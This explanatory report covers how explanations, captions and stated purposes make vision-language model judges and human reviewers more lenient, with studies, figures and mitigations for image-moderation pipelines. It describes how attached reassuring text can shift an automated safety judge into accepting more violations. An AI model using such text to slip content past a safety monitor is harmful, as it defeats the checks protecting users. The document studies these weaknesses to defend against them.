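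Fourteen vision-language models then judged whether each answer was correct, first without an explanation and later with one. The picture, question and answer stayed the same. A "plain" explanation justified the answer after it was given, and a chain-of-thought explanation was the reasoning written along with the answer.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
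| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

Plain explanations reduced the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected by 12.7 percentage points, and chain-of-thought explanations reduced it by 13.8. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques reduced it by 12.5 points, so ordinary explanations were just as misleading. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers.

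Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, *d′*, from its general reluctance to accept an answer, *c*:

$$d' = z(\text{wrong rejected}) - z(\text{right rejected})$$

$$c = \frac{z(\text{wrong rejected}) + z(\text{right rejected})}{2}$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. Without explanations, the averages in the table become −0.19 and −0.73, which gives a *d′* of 0.54 and a *c* of −0.46. With plain explanations, they become −0.53 and −1.15, so *d′* is about 0.61 and *c* is −0.84. The judges accepted answers much more readily but were hardly any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

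Cai and colleagues found that, on average across judges, *c* fell by 0.39 with plain explanations and 0.45 with chain of thought. The average changes in *d′*, +0.04 and +0.09, were too small to distinguish from zero. Ability may still have changed, since the error range for the first figure runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Some judges improved and others got worse.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two exceptions. With plain explanations, Gemini's rejection of wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%. Gemini became slightly stricter when any text was attached, even generic text with no argument, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered little for Gemini. Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on a separate set of pictures, explanations made Luna more accepting too.

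The generic text made the average judge slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made it much stricter. An explanation apparently has to support the particular answer to make judges more lenient. Even on 70 easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves with 93% accuracy, persuasive explanations made the judges reject fewer wrong answers, 77% instead of 84%.

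The commercial judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the effect might be weaker with more reasoning. But it persisted when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict.

### Captions and stated purposes

None of the 14 models was deciding whether to show an image. The nearest equivalent in an image product is a second judge that reads the first judge's verdict and reasons. The second judge might agree too readily with a verdict that comes with an explanation, such as "Withhold, because the blood is gratuitous." An operator can avoid this by giving the second judge the picture and the policy but not the first judge's reasons.

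The parallel with a generator's caption or a user's stated purpose is looser. The caption "oil painting of a field hospital" only describes the picture. A statement that the painting is for a lesson on military medicine gives a reason to show it, so it seems more likely to affect the verdict. But a safety judge may be more cautious, as the over-flagging in VLSU suggests, so the effect may not be the same size as in visual question answering.

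If a reassuring text shifted an image judge by the same amount, the effect would be like raising the judge's threshold. For a judge with 87.3% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, lowering the *z* value of both by 0.39 would reduce recall to about 77% and the false-positive rate to about 0.33%. Among a million images with 1,000 violations, the judge would miss about 226 violations instead of 127, and withhold about 3,300 permitted images instead of 9,990. The operator would not have chosen this trade-off, because the shift would depend on what the user or the generator had written.

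An operator can check whether this happens by running the judge on the same labeled images with and without the text and comparing the error rates. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the two prompt changes that helped most were instructing the judge to be conservative about accepting answers and instructing it to work out its own answer first. The benefit varied widely between models. The conservative instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

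An image judge could work in a similar order. It would first record a verdict based on the picture and the policy, then read the stated purpose and change the verdict only if the policy allows that purpose to affect it.

Drawing a box on the image may not protect against a misleading explanation. In another test, judges rejected 57.5% of wrong answers that came with plain explanations, and 50.3% when a red box also marked the object named in the answer. Systems such as VModA draw boxes to direct a judge's attention, and a box around the wrong object could make a mistaken claim more convincing.

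### Detail that the picture does not support

Models that judge answers about pictures also tend to favor the more detailed answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a park and a question about the park's name. One answer says the picture doesn't show the name, and the other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The model chose the second answer, although when asked the question directly, it correctly said the name was not visible.

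The picture had little influence on such choices. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it. Zou and colleagues found that it agreed 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they didn't. Most of that gap remained when the two answers were about the same length.

Their remedy, called BIRCH, gives the judge a corrected text to compare the answers with:

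1. The model checks each answer against the picture, then corrects or removes claims that the picture doesn't support.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text.
3. It compares the original answers with this reference and chooses between them.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 75.8%. When the more informative answer was worse, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. A simpler method, which uses the model's own answer as the reference, slightly lowered overall accuracy because the judge rejected true details that its own answer had left out. On one model, BIRCH increased the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

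The models in this study are fairly old, and choosing between two answers differs from choosing between "show" and "withhold". The result matters more for companies that use one model to grade another's rationales, because the grader could reward a judge for describing "a deep wound on the left arm of a soldier in a gray coat" whether or not the picture contains one. Checking each claim against the picture before grading the rationale should help, though a model that misread the picture once may misread it again.

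### Reasons in human review

A model's stated reason can save a reviewer time by pointing to a small badge or a line of print in the image, but it can also persuade the reviewer to accept a mistake. Experiments on other tasks suggest that reasons often make people more likely to agree with an AI system without making them better at catching its errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, using photographs, specifications and advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

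Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. This made them about 5 percentage points more likely to agree with correct advice, but they rejected wrong advice only 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%. They treated agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen cases where agreement did not indicate this. A moderation tool that shows separate labels for the image and the request could have the same effect. Even the group that saw the most information was right only 66.9% of the time, less often than the model alone.

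Arguments on both sides may work better than a single recommendation. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people look for illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the German law each post broke. One group saw a suggested law with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several laws with none preselected, and a third had no help from AI.

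| | Suggestion with rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

On these figures, the single suggestion gives better results overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Judges may fall well short of that on the images they withhold, as in the earlier example with 8% precision. Reviewers would soon distrust a judge that was wrong so often. A judge that is right about three-quarters of the time may be more dangerous, because it is right often enough that reviewers trust it but still makes many mistakes.

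The arguments didn't improve the explanations people wrote for their reports. When the AI favored a law that was too broad, most people in both groups still chose a severe measure such as removal.

The images that most need human judgment may also be the ones where people rely on the model too much. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, their accuracy did not clearly improve, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

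None of these studies involved professional moderators reviewing pictures, and such moderators may be harder to sway. Still, it seems sensible for reviewers to record their own verdict before reading the judge's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead tests showing people supporting explanations only when their trust in the AI is low.

Reviewers should also not judge a verdict by the quality of its reason. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that vision-language models can reach a correct answer through claims that don't match the image, or describe the image accurately and still answer wrongly. If a model's reason mentions a wound that isn't there, the reviewer should recheck the whole image, because it may break the rule in some other way.

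### What to tell the user

There appears to be little public research on what notices image generators show users when a judge withholds a picture, or on whether those notices help. Stable Diffusion's early checker returned a black picture, which gave the user no way to tell which rule was involved.

The European Union's Digital Services Act generally requires services such as social platforms to give a specific reason when they remove or restrict a user's content, and to state whether they used automated means. Sekwenz and colleagues mention that language models already help write these explanations. It is less clear whether the duty covers an image that a generator made but never showed.

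A notice has to be true, even if it doesn't explain what happened inside the judge. Any notice that names a violation is false if the picture was permitted, as 92% of withheld pictures would be at 8% precision. For those pictures, "This picture contains gratuitous violence" would be false, but "An automated check flagged this picture under our rule on graphic violence" would be true as long as the judge had chosen that category.

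The second wording also gives the user something to appeal against. It would help to add whether the check stopped the request, an uploaded photograph or the finished picture, because the user's next step depends on which it was. A user whose request broke a rule can change the request, but if a permitted request produced a bloody picture, trying again may be enough.

A product can show the user a fixed notice based on the judge's category instead of the judge's own text. The notice is less detailed, but it won't describe wounds that aren't in the picture or make mistaken claims about the user's intentions. The reviewer who handles an appeal can be given the full rationale and check it against the picture.
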